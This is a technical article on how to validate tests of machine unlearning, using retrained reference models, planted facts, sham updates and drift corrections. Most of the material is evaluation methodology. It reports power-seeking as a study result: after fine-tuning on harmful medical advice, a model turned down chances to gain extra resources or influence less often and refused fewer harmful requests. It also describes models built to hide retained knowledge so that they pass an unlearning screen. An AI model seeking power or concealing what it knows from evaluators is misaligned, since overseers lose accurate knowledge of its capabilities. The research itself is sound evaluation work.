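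The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget the Challenger disaster using only direct questions, as an earlier benchmark had done. They then repeated the training with their own dataset, SUITE, which adds reverse questions to the forget set. It also adds questions just outside the target to the retain set, such as questions with the same wording about other subjects and questions that use "Challenger" in another sense. The table gives the percentage of facts that the model still revealed. The PDU method treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem.

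| Method | Direct-only training, direct questions | Direct-only training, all questions | SUITE training, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 16% | 4% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 12% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 36% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 100% |

After the first training, all four methods appeared to have worked when judged by direct questions, but NPO and PDU had almost completely failed when judged by all the questions. With better training data, the same methods removed most of this knowledge, though someone might have concluded from the first result that they couldn't.

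Peleg and colleagues attribute the improvement to data that mark the boundary between what to forget and what to keep. For NPO and PDU, most of the improvement was on reverse questions, where the share of facts that remained after NPO fell from 92% to zero. Much of that gain may come from training on reverse questions, which SUITE's forget set includes and the direct-only set does not. The effect of the clearer boundary is easier to see in GradDiff's accuracy on the retain set, which was 23.8% after direct-only training and 45.2% after SUITE, compared with 51.1% for the original model.

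RMU did not benefit, and its model still revealed every fact. The failure may therefore lie in the method, but other settings might have changed the result. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compared RMU with KL Min, which combines gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's other outputs close to the original's. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU did clearly better and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min did much better than RMU.

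## Positive controls for the measurement: models known to lack the target

Even when a procedure works, the test of its effect can be wrong. It can miss a removal that took place or report one that did not. For example, Peleg and colleagues' direct questions failed to detect most of what a model retained about the Challenger disaster after NPO.

Testing only the unlearned model can't expose such errors, because nobody knows what it still contains. Experimenters can expose them by running the same test on models whose status they know. The test should find the target in the original model but not in a reference model retrained without it. The reference is the positive control for the measurement, because the test should detect a change from the original there.

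Suppose a test counts the target as removed when accuracy falls below 30%, but a reference model retrained without the target scores 38% because the wording of the options hints at some answers. The test would fail a model even if the target had been perfectly deleted, and an unlearned model that passed would probably be damaged or trained to avoid the right answers.

### A perfect deletion that failed the test

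Gulati and Wunder refuse to use a membership test until it has passed this check. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on documents from two collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (extracts from books). They then repeated the fine-tuning without the forget set. For each record $z$, they divided the loss under the tested model $\theta$ by the loss under the base model $\theta_0$:

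$$s(z)=\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta;z)}{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0;z)}.$$

The division corrects for texts that are easy to predict even for a model that has not trained on them. A low ratio suggests that the model trained on the record. The AUC ranks records by this ratio, so a value below 0.5 means that records in the forget set tend to have lower ratios than the comparison records.

Their *reference gate* requires the retrained models to have an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. If they don't, the researchers reject the test before judging any unlearning method with it. The averages over three runs were:

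| Collection | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

ArxivMIA passed, but BookMIA failed badly. With the retrained Llama models, the forget-set record looked more familiar than the comparison record in about 88% of BookMIA pairs, although these models had not been fine-tuned on any of the forget set.

The comparison records are the likely cause. BookMIA labels its extracts by whether a base model probably saw them in pretraining, and the two groups come from different sets of books. Gulati and Wunder took both the forget set and the retain set from the "probably seen" group, and the comparison records from the other group. The retrained models had been trained on 800 extracts from the same group as the forget set and none from the comparison group. That training probably made the forget-set extracts easier to predict. The test was meant to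 detect fine-tuning on particular records, but it also detected which group they came from.

Testing the base model would not have revealed this mismatch, because the AUC between the two groups was about 0.46 on both collections before any fine-tuning. The mismatch mattered only after a model had trained on one of the pools.

Without a retrained reference, an evaluator would have read 0.257 as a failed deletion. She could also have read 0.5 as a successful one, even though a method could reach 0.5 on this comparison only by making the forget set look less familiar than it does to a model never fine-tuned on it.

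To check their explanation, Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison records with 300 unused extracts from the same pool as the forget set. They kept the same Qwen checkpoints and threshold, and the AUC moved from 0.257 to 0.523. Text length can't explain this change, because every scored BookMIA extract filled the 512-token limit. But they devised the fix after seeing the failure, and they tried it only on Qwen. Nobody has shown that it would also correct the larger error with Llama.

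Another response is to keep the flawed comparison and change the target AUC. *OpenUnlearning* notes that benchmarks such as MUSE adjust a membership score by the retrained model's AUC, because a perfectly matched comparison set is hard to build. On BookMIA with Qwen, the target would be 0.257. This works if the difference between the pools affects the unlearned and retrained models equally. But general damage to a model may erase the difference between its scores on the two pools, which would make its AUC hard to interpret.

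A broken model can still pass a test that the gate approves. With the repaired comparison, a model trained with strong gradient ascent scored an almost perfect 0.501, yet training had collapsed in two of three runs. On ArxivMIA, four of seven strengths of gradient ascent gave an average AUC inside the accepted band, while perplexity on the retain set rose by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. Gulati and Wunder therefore also require targeted forgetting and preserved ability, and they measure how far scores move when nothing is deleted. The retrained Llama models met all the requirements on ArxivMIA in all three runs, so the requirements are achievable. None of the approximate methods met them at any setting tested.

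### A panel of models with known answers

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* applies the same idea to invented facts. The researchers continued the pretraining of nine small models, from 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on a mixture of Wikipedia text and eight nonsense facts. The models had to forget four facts and keep the other four, so going back to the base model would not count as a solution. The researchers built the retrained reference by replaying the same training without the four facts to be forgotten. Five random seeds per model gave 45 test cases, which they call cells.

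Their main test, which they call a screen, asks about the facts in phrasings that no model saw in training. It also uses 16 *probe facts* of the same kind that nobody taught to any model. For each fact, it measures how much the loss has changed from the base model $M_0$ to the candidate $C$:

$$\Delta_i=\mathcal{L}(C;i)-\mathcal{L}(M_0;i).$$

If the candidate has forgotten the four facts, their changes should be similar to those of the probe facts. If their changes are significantly lower, the forget facts are still easier for the candidate than they should be, and the screen rejects it. Because this compares a model with itself, general damage, which raises the loss on everything, does not count as forgetting.

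The researchers then ran the screen on models whose status they knew, using a set of question templates that they had kept sealed until then. Some of these models had the facts but hid them:

| Model | Has the forget facts? | Rejected by the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all eight facts | Yes | 45 of 45 |
| Retrained reference | No | 1 of 45 |
| Router | Yes, hidden | 35 of 45 |
| Suppressed answers | Yes, hidden | 17 of 45 |

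The first two rows show the results a good test should produce. In a separate audit with other templates, the screen accepted the reference in 43 cells instead of 44. If the cells are independent, zero misses in 45 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6.4% at 95% confidence. But the cells share nine base models, and if only those nine count as independent cases, the limit is 28.3%.

The *router* sends any question that names a forget-set subject to the base model and everything else to the model that knows all the facts. The screen caught it in most cells, but indirectly. The base model's answers showed exactly zero change on the forget facts, while the other model had drifted on the probe facts, so the two sets didn't match. A router built from a model with less drift would be harder to catch.

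In the last row, the researchers took the model that had learned everything and lowered the raw score of each forget-fact answer by 10 before the model chose its next token. This left the knowledge intact, but the screen still accepted the model in 28 cells because it tests only for too little forgetting, and the change made the facts look more forgotten than facts that had never been taught. Further checks for excessive forgetting and lost ability caught many of these cases, but the full set of tests still passed the model in 12 cells. The researchers therefore limit their claim to models produced by ordinary unlearning methods, excluding models built to fool the screen.

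These hidden-knowledge models matter because a test that separates full knowledge from complete ignorance can still fail on cases in between. A common way to judge unlearning is to compare the candidate's predictions with those of the retrained reference, using the phrasings from training. When the researchers used new phrasings, they found that candidates rated adequate by this comparison still held the forget facts. The candidates' loss on those facts averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16), which makes the right answer about 17 times as probable.

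Running the comparison only on the model with all the facts and on the reference would probably not have exposed the problem, since the first has the facts in every phrasing and the reference has them in none. The problem arises in models that have unlearned particular sentences. The screen rejected between 77% and 87% of the candidates from methods that train against such sentences, including gradient ascent and NPO, because they still held the facts.

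The screen has a problem similar to BookMIA's. It is based on the assumption that a forgotten fact should be as hard to predict as one the model was never taught. In TOFU, a model can partly guess the answers about one fictitious author from the style of the others. The retrained reference model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forget set, compared with about 8 on new questions that no model had seen. On TOFU, the screen rejected all 16 candidates with every seed. To pass, a candidate would have had to forget far more than a retrained model does.

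### A certificate that its own reference failed

The same researchers had planned to combine the screen with two fixed limits and to certify any candidate that met all three conditions. The first limit required the candidate's loss on the facts to keep to be at most 0.5 nats. The second used a *round trip*, in which they taught the candidate the forget facts again and measured how far its other predictions then were from those of the model that had learned all eight facts. This distance also had to be at most 0.5 nats. They reasoned that a cleanly edited model would return to where it started, while a damaged one would not.

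Only 3 of 820 candidates qualified, but the retrained reference, which is as close to a correct deletion as the experiment can get, qualified in only 1 of 45 cells. The candidates' low pass rate is therefore not enough to show that unlearning methods rarely work. The reference usually passed the screen, but it met the limit on kept facts in 11 cells and the round-trip limit in 7.

Even the model that had learned all eight facts, with nothing removed, met the limit on kept facts in only 4 cells. Its median loss on those facts was 1.20 nats, because the training had never taught them well enough to reach 0.5. The round trip was also too strict. When the researchers trained this model again on facts it had already learned, it moved more than 0.5 nats from its starting point in 31 cells. Much of that movement was the effect of more training. With 15 steps, three of the five model families stayed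 within the limit, and the distance generally grew with more steps.

The researchers had decided in advance what they would conclude if the reference failed, and they withdrew the certificate. The 3 in 820 result reflected the limits and gave almost no information about the methods. They learned this without any new unlearning runs, by running the same tests on two models they already had.

### Real deletions that the test missed

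A test may also fail to detect a deletion because it measures the wrong part of the model's response. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 image classifiers on photographs of pets and aircraft. They retrained models with one photograph left out at a time, so that each deletion was certain to have happened. They then used a membership test to distinguish models that had trained on the photograph from the one that had not.

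The test missed many of these deletions. It initially used only the part of the model's internal activations that feeds its final classification, or 36 numbers per image for the pets. In one analysis, it detected the deletion of 7.8% of the photographs only when it used more of the activations. It first detected the deletion of one English cocker spaniel photograph at 256 numbers, and it missed the deletion of an American bulldog photograph even with all 512. The models were the same throughout, so the early misses were failures of the test.

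The 7.8% figure is uncertain because there was only one retrained model for each missing photograph, so we don't know how often the same deletion would be detected again. The researchers allowed up to 5% false alarms at each of ten settings, so some of the late detections may also be false alarms. For the spaniel, reading more of the activations raised the false alarm rate from 4% at 256 numbers to 8% at 512. Deleting one photograph out of several thousand is also a much smaller change than most unlearning experiments attempt.

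A second experiment by Luo and colleagues shows the problem more cleanly. They trained small networks to generate colour-shape pairs from 16 colours and 16 shapes, giving 256 possible pairs. For each pair, they retrained a network without it and drew 1,020 outputs. They then ran different tests on the same outputs. A deletion counted as covered if a test detected it at least 90% of the time and raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every other deletion.

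Tests that counted colours and shapes separately covered none of the 256 deletions. Removing the red circle makes both red and circles slightly rarer, but removing the red triangle makes red rarer by the same amount. A test that counted whole pairs covered all 256. The outputs contained the evidence, but counting colours and shapes separately discarded it. An evaluator can lose evidence in a similar way by reducing a model's answers to one average score.

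The pair-counting test could also flag unrequested deletions. After gradient ascent or NPO without a term to protect the other pairs, it always detected the requested deletion but covered none of the 256, because it also flagged pairs that should have survived. Checking only the requested pair would have given both methods a perfect score.

### Grading the usual metrics

For language models, *OpenUnlearning* gives the broadest comparison of this kind. It uses two pools of 30 models each, all built from Llama-3.2-1B. Models in one pool had learned about the 20 TOFU authors in the forget set, some from question-and-answer pairs and others from biographies or rewordings. Models in the other pool had trained on similar material without that information. The researchers scored all 60 models with 12 metrics and calculated each metric's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen model with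 the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it.

They also tested how stable each metric's results were on unlearned models by rounding the models' weights to 4 bits and, separately, by training the models again on the forget set. In the table, 1 is the best score in every column. A low score for rounding means apparent forgetting tended to disappear at 4 bits. A low score for relearning means unlearned models regained the knowledge faster than a retrained reference model learned it for the first time.

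| Metric | Separates the two pools (AUC) | Rounding | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

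The *truth ratio* compares the probability of a reworded correct answer with that of a similar wrong one. *Extraction strength* measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. *Exact memorisation* is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly.

With 30 models in each pool, the standard error of an AUC around 0.92 is roughly 0.04, so the order of the top four means little. The gap between them and the bottom of the table is more convincing. Word overlap ranks the wrong model higher about one time in five, perhaps because a model can match the style of an answer without knowing the fact. The probability of a reworded answer does so 29% of the time. Its excellent relearning score is no compensation, since a metric that hardly responds to knowledge has little to respond to when the knowledge returns. (The researchers point out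 that a metric with a constant value would be perfectly robust and useless.)

The AUCs cover only models that either openly know the facts or never learned them. An unlearned model that hides what it knows belongs to neither pool. The truth ratio separated the two pools best, yet many of the unlearned models that passed it relearned the facts suspiciously fast. An experimenter can use the AUC to discard poor metrics, but a high AUC doesn't establish that a metric will detect suppression.

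### When retraining costs too much

The obvious objection to all these checks is that they need models that never learned the target, and retraining a frontier model just to validate a test is too expensive. One retrained copy may not be enough, either. When *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* rebuilt its reference model with the same recipe, the loss on some facts shifted by around 0.9 nats, and by almost 3 in the least stable model family. The paper used only small models because every cell needed its own reference.

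Gulati and Wunder reply that only whoever validates the test has to retrain models, and that they don't have to repeat this for each deletion. A small set of retraining runs can calibrate a test that evaluators then use on many methods that need less compute. If retraining is practical for a particular request, they add, the developer can release the retrained model. But they concede that an evaluator who can't run even a representative set of these controls won't have the same level of evidence. Their answer also applies only to fine-tuning, where the experimenter knows exactly which records were used and can leave some out. This isn't possible when the pretraining corpus is unknown. Three substitutes need less compute, but none fully replaces these controls.

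Validating the test on a small model before using it on a large one catches faults in the test itself, such as impossible thresholds or questions that give the answer away. It doesn't prove that the test behaves the same way at the larger scale. BookMIA's AUC differed by a factor of two even between models of similar size. A larger model may also be able to infer a missing fact from what it retains, which would change the score that a correct deletion should produce.

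Planted facts allow the experimenter to run the control on the large model itself. She fine-tunes one copy on invented facts and another on similar material without them, so only the first has the target. Testing both can show that the test tells them apart in the model she cares about. It doesn't show that her virology questions work, because those are different questions, and a model may store knowledge from pretraining in a form that the test for planted facts would miss. The *Hubble* models and their matching reference partly address this problem, but only for the passages planted in their pretraining data.

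For hazardous knowledge, the closest substitute for a retrained reference is a model pretrained on filtered data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens and released the models, so other evaluators can use them without paying for the pretraining.

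Results from filtered models already show how a model known to lack the target knowledge can be used to check an unlearning test. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not improve these models' answers about hazardous biology, but it quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations when it processes the target subject. Because nothing returned in the models that lacked the knowledge, its return after unrelated training is good evidence that it had been hidden.

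O'Brien and colleagues also ran a test that did worse, searching for small changes to the activations that would make a model answer correctly. These changes raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without answer options. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Someone who ran this test only on an unlearned model could easily have taken the higher score as proof that the knowledge was still there.

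We can be less sure that a filtered model lacks the target knowledge than that a retrained reference does, because a list of keywords can miss documents that teach the same thing in other words. The researchers also chose to filter too much rather than too little, so the models may lack harmless biology that an ideal unlearned model would keep. Their ordinary model answered only about 50% of the hazardous-biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so there is little room to check whether a test can detect partial removal. A control for cyber knowledge, or for a much larger model, would require another pair of pretraining runs.

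## How ordinary fine-tuning can look like unlearning

Suppose an evaluator trusts her test and runs it on the right checkpoint. The model answered 70% of the questions about the target correctly before unlearning and 60% afterwards. Most unlearning methods train the model further, and any further training can change a score, so some of this drop may be *baseline drift*, the change that would have happened without any attempt to remove the target.

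### Where drift comes from

A model that trains on new material often gets worse at other things. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, tested this with image classifiers. They froze each classifier's internal features and trained a new final layer to recognise flowers. Accuracy was 89.7% with the original model's features, 90.3% with those of a retrained reference model, 79.6% after plain fine-tuning, and 78.0% after an unlearning method called AMUN. Someone who compared AMUN only with the original model would attribute the whole 11.7-point drop to unlearning, even though fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by 10.1 points.

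Drift isn't always that large. In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026), 60 steps of fine-tuning on the retain set changed the original model's loss on the records to be deleted from 0.932 to 0.930 times that of an exactly retrained model. Experimenters therefore need to measure drift in their own set-up.

Training can also change how a model responds without changing what it knows. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers. The fine-tuned model used up its token limit before answering at least once on 30% of the test questions, while the unmodified model almost never did. Marking those missing answers as wrong would make this look like lost knowledge.

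The same harmless training lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 87.1% to 78.6%. Kaplan cautions that this drop is within the noise, since the test had only 35 requests and could reliably detect only differences of 11 points or more. He saw larger drops in Llama 3.1 8B (19 points) and in Qwen with its reasoning switched off (31 points), though he had not planned those comparisons. A drop like this would look like success in an experiment meant to unlearn refusal, and it could look like knowledge coming back in one that tests for hazardous knowledge with free-text questions.

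Two runs with identical settings can also give different results, because training involves random choices. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) repeated one unlearning run with three random seeds. The original model solved 45 of 150 maths problems, and the three unlearned models solved 37, 37 and 41. A run with a lower learning rate also scored 41, so one run at each setting would not be enough to tell the two settings apart.

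Global damage is different because the forgetting objective itself often causes it. Gradient ascent can ruin a model that would still work after the same number of ordinary training steps. A sham update that trains only on the retain set won't reproduce this damage, so evaluators have to account for it separately.

### Building a sham update

To build a sham update, the experimenter repeats the unlearning run without the forgetting part. For GradDiff, she can set the weight of the gradient-ascent term to zero and leave everything else unchanged. The learning rate, number of steps, trainable weights, and retain data need to match those of the unlearning run.

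*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) shows why the learning rate matters. One of its procedures runs gradient ascent for two passes through the forget set at a learning rate of 0.001, then trains normally on the retain set at a rate that peaks at 0.1. That peak is 100 times higher, so the normal training could easily cause more of the final change than the ascent does. The paper therefore includes a control model that is only fine-tuned on the retain set, using the same learning-rate schedule as the normal training. A control trained at 0.001 throughout would probably drift much less, and the unlearned model's extra drift would be mistaken for an effect of unlearning.

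A sham update that is too short causes the same error, but matching the length can be hard. Gulati and Wunder gave their fine-tuned and retrained models six passes through the data. The retrained models had only 800 records instead of 1,000, so they trained for 150 steps instead of 186. They acknowledge that their comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of deletion from that of less training. Training the retrained models for 186 steps would have required more than seven passes through the retained records, which could have had its own effects.

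If the number of training steps might explain a result, the experimenter can repeat the comparison with the steps matched. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that removing concepts from an image generator one after another moved its weights further than removing them all together. But the one-at-a-time runs had used a fixed number of steps, while the others stopped once the model had forgotten enough. When the researchers repeated the comparison so that the one-at-a-time runs got no more steps than the others, the difference remained.

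The sham update should also train the same weights as the unlearning run. If the unlearning run can change every weight and the sham update only a small adapter, the sham update may drift less and make the unlearning look more effective than it was. If the sham update is the one that can change every weight, its drift could hide real engagement.

The retain data should be the same examples in the same order. Otherwise, the comparison will include the effect of training on different examples. Kaplan's study of harmful medical advice is a good precedent. He used the same 6,000 questions for every model and changed only how many of the answers were harmful.

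It is less obvious what should replace the forget set. If the sham update leaves it out, the unlearned model will have trained on a kind of text that the sham model never saw. To avoid this, the sham update could apply the same forgetting objective to unrelated text in the same format. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) took a similar approach outside unlearning, with "placebo" models trained on irrelevant text in a similar style. If the target is facts about a real author, for example, the sham update could run NPO on invented biographies. This would also reproduce some of the general damage that NPO does. But if the invented text overlaps with the target, the sham update will remove part of the target too, and the estimate of engagement will be too small.

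Some experimenters match the size of the change instead of the training recipe. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) steers a language model towards Hindi and compares this with interventions tuned to shift the model's output probabilities by the same average amount. Ilharco and colleagues' random vector was also a control of this type. Controls like these can show whether any change of that size would have the same effect, but not what ordinary training would have done.

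An unlearning run can also be a sham update by accident. In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) tested a technique that slightly alters training images and their labels in a direction meant to cause forgetting. They checked the code on 5,000 images and found that the label changes were too small for the computer's number format to register. The model had trained on unchanged labels, so any change in it in that version of the experiment came from ordinary fine-tuning.

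The researchers also corrected an error in how the code altered the images. After the correction, the version that did little harm to the model changed accuracy on the forget set by only 0.1 points more than accuracy on the retain set, or one image in a sample of 1,024. Plain fine-tuning did at least as well.

Wu and colleagues' figures for AMUN are also close to those for fine-tuning. After AMUN, the classifiers still recognised 99.70% of the images they were supposed to forget, compared with 99.74% after fine-tuning on the retain set. On a combined measure of distance from a retrained model, where lower is better, AMUN scored 3.92 and fine-tuning 3.98, while SalUn, another unlearning method, scored 2.30. The researchers offer these averages over nine runs only as a description, but the figures give little evidence that AMUN did more than fine-tuning in this setting.

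### Subtracting the drift

The engagement measure $E$ already corrects for drift. It is the fall in the unlearned model's score minus the fall in the sham-updated model's, and the original model's score cancels out:

$$E=[s(\theta_{\text{orig}})-s(\theta_u)]-[s(\theta_{\text{orig}})-s(\theta_{\text{sham}})]=s(\theta_{\text{sham}})-s(\theta_u).$$

The original model's score is still worth measuring because it shows whether that model contained the target knowledge and how large the drift was.

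Suppose that three models take the same test of 500 questions. The original model gets 350 right (70%), the sham-updated model 310 (62%) and the unlearned model 300 (60%). The naive effect is a fall of 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 16, so it would pass an ordinary significance test. But the sham update lowered the score by 8 points without aiming at anything, which leaves a net effect of 2. Treating the two test results as independent, the standard error of the net effect is

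$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{500}+\frac{0.60\times0.40}{500}}\approx0.031.$$

The 95% interval runs from about an 8-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the unlearning may have had a modest effect on the target or none at all.

Because both models answered the same questions, a *paired* analysis is usually more precise. Suppose both models answered 270 questions correctly, only the sham-updated model answered another 40 correctly, and only the unlearned model answered another 30 correctly. Only the 70 questions on which they differ contribute to the uncertainty, and the standard error falls to about 1.7 points. The interval is now much narrower, from a 5.3-point fall to a 1.3-point rise, but it still includes zero.

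Neither interval fully accounts for differences between training runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one unlearned model and one sham-updated model has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from this cause alone. Averaging over five of each would reduce it to 1.3. Adding test questions can't replace these extra runs, because it only measures the same two models more precisely.

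Kaplan's results show how much the choice of comparison can matter. After training on harmful medical advice alone, Qwen refused 62.3% of harmful requests, 24.8 points below the unmodified model. Kaplan instead compares it with the model trained on correct advice, a difference of 16.3 points. The other 8.5 points, about a third of the apparent effect, could have come from fine-tuning itself, although the uncertainty about that drift applies here too.

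Drift can also make an effect look too small. Kaplan tested whether Qwen turned down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task required. With reasoning switched off, the unmodified model did so 82.8% of the time, the model trained on correct advice 87.8%, and the model trained on harmful advice 44.8%. Comparing the last model with the unmodified one gives an effect of 38 points, while subtracting the drift gives 43. (The 5-point rise after correct advice was only marginally significant, and it stopped being so when Kaplan set aside replies that took no position.)

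### A further subtraction for damage

If the unlearning may have damaged the model, the experimenter can also test it on items unrelated to the target. With $c$ as the score on those items, the targeted part of the effect is

$$E_{\text{target}}=[s(\theta_{\text{sham}})-s(\theta_u)]-[c(\theta_{\text{sham}})-c(\theta_u)].$$

Suppose a harsher unlearning run lowers the target score to 40%, compared with 62% after the sham update. On 500 unrelated questions, the unlearned model scores 50% and the sham-updated model 66%. General damage could then account for 16 points of the 22-point effect on the target, leaving 6. The extra subtraction also widens the 95% interval from about 6 points either way to about 8.5, if all four scores are independent. It is therefore best to report both the 22-point and the 6-point effects.

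*Compared to What?* (2026) makes a similar correction with invented entities that no model was taught. It measures general damage by comparing the unlearned model with a model that never learned the forget set, using the probabilities each assigns to answers about these entities. Any further change on the forget set is specific to that set. In these tests, unlearning pushed the probabilities of the forgotten answers well below the level for facts never taught. The probabilities for the invented entities changed much less, so general damage explained only a small part of the effect.

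Entities unfamiliar to every model can serve this purpose because the paper measures probabilities. On a multiple-choice test, the models would already score near chance on questions about these entities, so their scores could hardly fall. For such a test, the unrelated items should be questions that the original model answers about as accurately as questions about the target.

It is also hard to decide how unrelated the items should be. Diamant and colleagues found that general benchmarks missed severe losses of harmless knowledge close to the forget set, so an experimenter who uses only distant items may subtract too little damage. But answering a question about a neighbouring subject may require the target knowledge itself. Part of the drop in score would then come from successful unlearning, and she would subtract too much. Scoring nearby and distant items separately would show how much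 her conclusion depends on this choice.

Comparing how far a model's activations have moved is a poor substitute for comparing its answers. An earlier version of *Compared to What?* treated a change as specific to the forget set only if activations on that set had moved at least 1.5 times as far as those on control items. This rule would have rejected a known removal in GPT-2, where the ratio was between 1.08 and 1.40. That range overlaps the ranges for a model never taught the facts (1.02 to 1.26) and for NPO (1.04 to 1.33). The ratio measures how far activations moved, which is weak evidence of whether the information in them changed.

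In a related case, Kaplan found that training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted an internal measure of power-seeking, although the model did not behave any worse. The additional shift from harmful advice was about half as large. Without the comparison model trained on correct advice, he would have attributed the total shift to the harmful advice.

### What the estimate assumes

Comparing the unlearned model with the sham-updated model relies mainly on the assumption that, without the forgetting objective, the unlearned model would have drifted exactly as the sham-updated model did. Economists call this assumption "parallel trends" when they compare a region that adopted a policy with one that did not. It can fail because the forgetting objective can affect what the model learns from the rest of its training. For example, gradient ascent may stop the model from picking up the answer format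 of the retain set, so the two models will differ in format as well as knowledge. Checking how many questions each model answers at all would help reveal the difference in format.

The subtraction also works only if the sham-updated model scores well above chance. If it scores 30% on a four-option test, even complete removal should lower the score by only about 5 points, because guessing gives 25%. In such cases, the probability the model assigns to the right answer is a better measure.

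Finally, the sham update must not remove or teach the target. If the retain set contains facts that help the model answer questions about the target, the sham update may raise the model's score on those questions, and the difference between the sham-updated and unlearned models will include that gain. Using planted facts with no connection to the retain set avoids this problem, which is common with real knowledge.

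### How far a model moves when nothing is deleted

Gulati and Wunder measured drift on a scale set by real deletion. Their *targeted shift fraction* divides the change in a model's loss by the change that retraining without the forget set causes:

$$\mathrm{TSF}(P)=\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_u;P)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{orig}};P)}{\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{ref}};D_f)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{orig}};D_f)}.$$

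Here $D_f$ is the forget set, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the retrained reference, and $P$ is either the forget set or the retain set. On the forget set, a fraction of 0 means the average loss has not moved, and 1 means it has moved as far as retraining would move it. For example, if the original model's loss on the forget set is 1.5 nats and the retrained reference's is 2.5, an unlearned model with a loss of 1.8 has a targeted shift fraction of 0.3.

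They also calculated the fraction for models that had not undergone unlearning. A *null refit* repeats the original fine-tuning on all the records with a different random seed. A *routine update* trains the fine-tuned model on 200 new records, as a company might when maintaining a product. The table gives averages over three runs on the forget set.

| Model | Forget set deleted? | ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
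|---|---|---|---|
| Null refit | No | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Routine update | No | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retrained reference | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained reference, then routine update | Yes | 0.911 | 0.947 |

BookMIA had failed the reference gate because of its comparison records, but these figures don't use those records.

The null refits stayed close to zero, so random variation between runs was small here. The routine update moved the loss on ArxivMIA by 13% of the distance that real deletion would, without deleting anything. An unlearning method that scored 0.13 on that collection would have moved the loss no further than this update did. These figures aren't a precise correction for drift in an unlearning run, because the update used new records, while the unlearning methods trained on the forget and retain sets. A matched sham update might have drifted more or less.

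The last row shows that drift can also depend on what the model has already learned. The update raised the loss on the forget set in the model that had trained on those records, but lowered it in the model that had not. This shrank the gap between the two models from 1 to 0.78 on ArxivMIA and from 1 to 0.88 on BookMIA. The first model may have been losing memorised details while the second was getting better at that general kind of text. An experimenter who gives both models the same later training should therefore expect the measured effect to change.

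### When damage passes for forgetting

A broken model predicts all text badly, so it does about equally poorly on forgotten and unseen records, and the AUC of a membership test moves towards 0.5. This is probably how four of Gulati and Wunder's seven gradient-ascent settings reached chance level on ArxivMIA while ruining the model. A membership test alone would have made the most damaging settings look successful.

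The same thing happens with accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set to 20.0%, which could look like the strongest forgetting of any method they tried. But accuracy on the retain set was only 20.4%. Compared with their fine-tuned classifiers, which can serve as a rough sham update, accuracy was 79.7 points lower on the forget set and 79.5 points lower on the retain set, so only about 0.2 points of the drop was specific to the forget set. A low score was also the wrong goal, because the researchers had chosen the deleted images at random, and a retrained model still recognised 94.8% of them after learning from similar ones.

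Some gradient ascent runs mainly affect the data they target. In the materials study, gradient ascent raised the loss on the deleted records to about three times that of a retrained model, while general prediction error rose by only 8.3%. The increase in loss is far too large to count as faithful deletion, but general damage can't explain most of it.

An earlier attempt to correct for damage works on the weights instead of the scores. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, proposed a procedure called "unlearning with control". The "control" here is an adjustment to the strength of unlearning, and the procedure has no control group. It mixes the weights of the original and unlearned models,

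$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{orig}}+\alpha\,\theta_u,$$

and chooses the largest $\alpha$ that preserves a set share of the original score on the retain set. Once every method has been brought to roughly the same level of retained ability, the evaluator compares how much each has forgotten.

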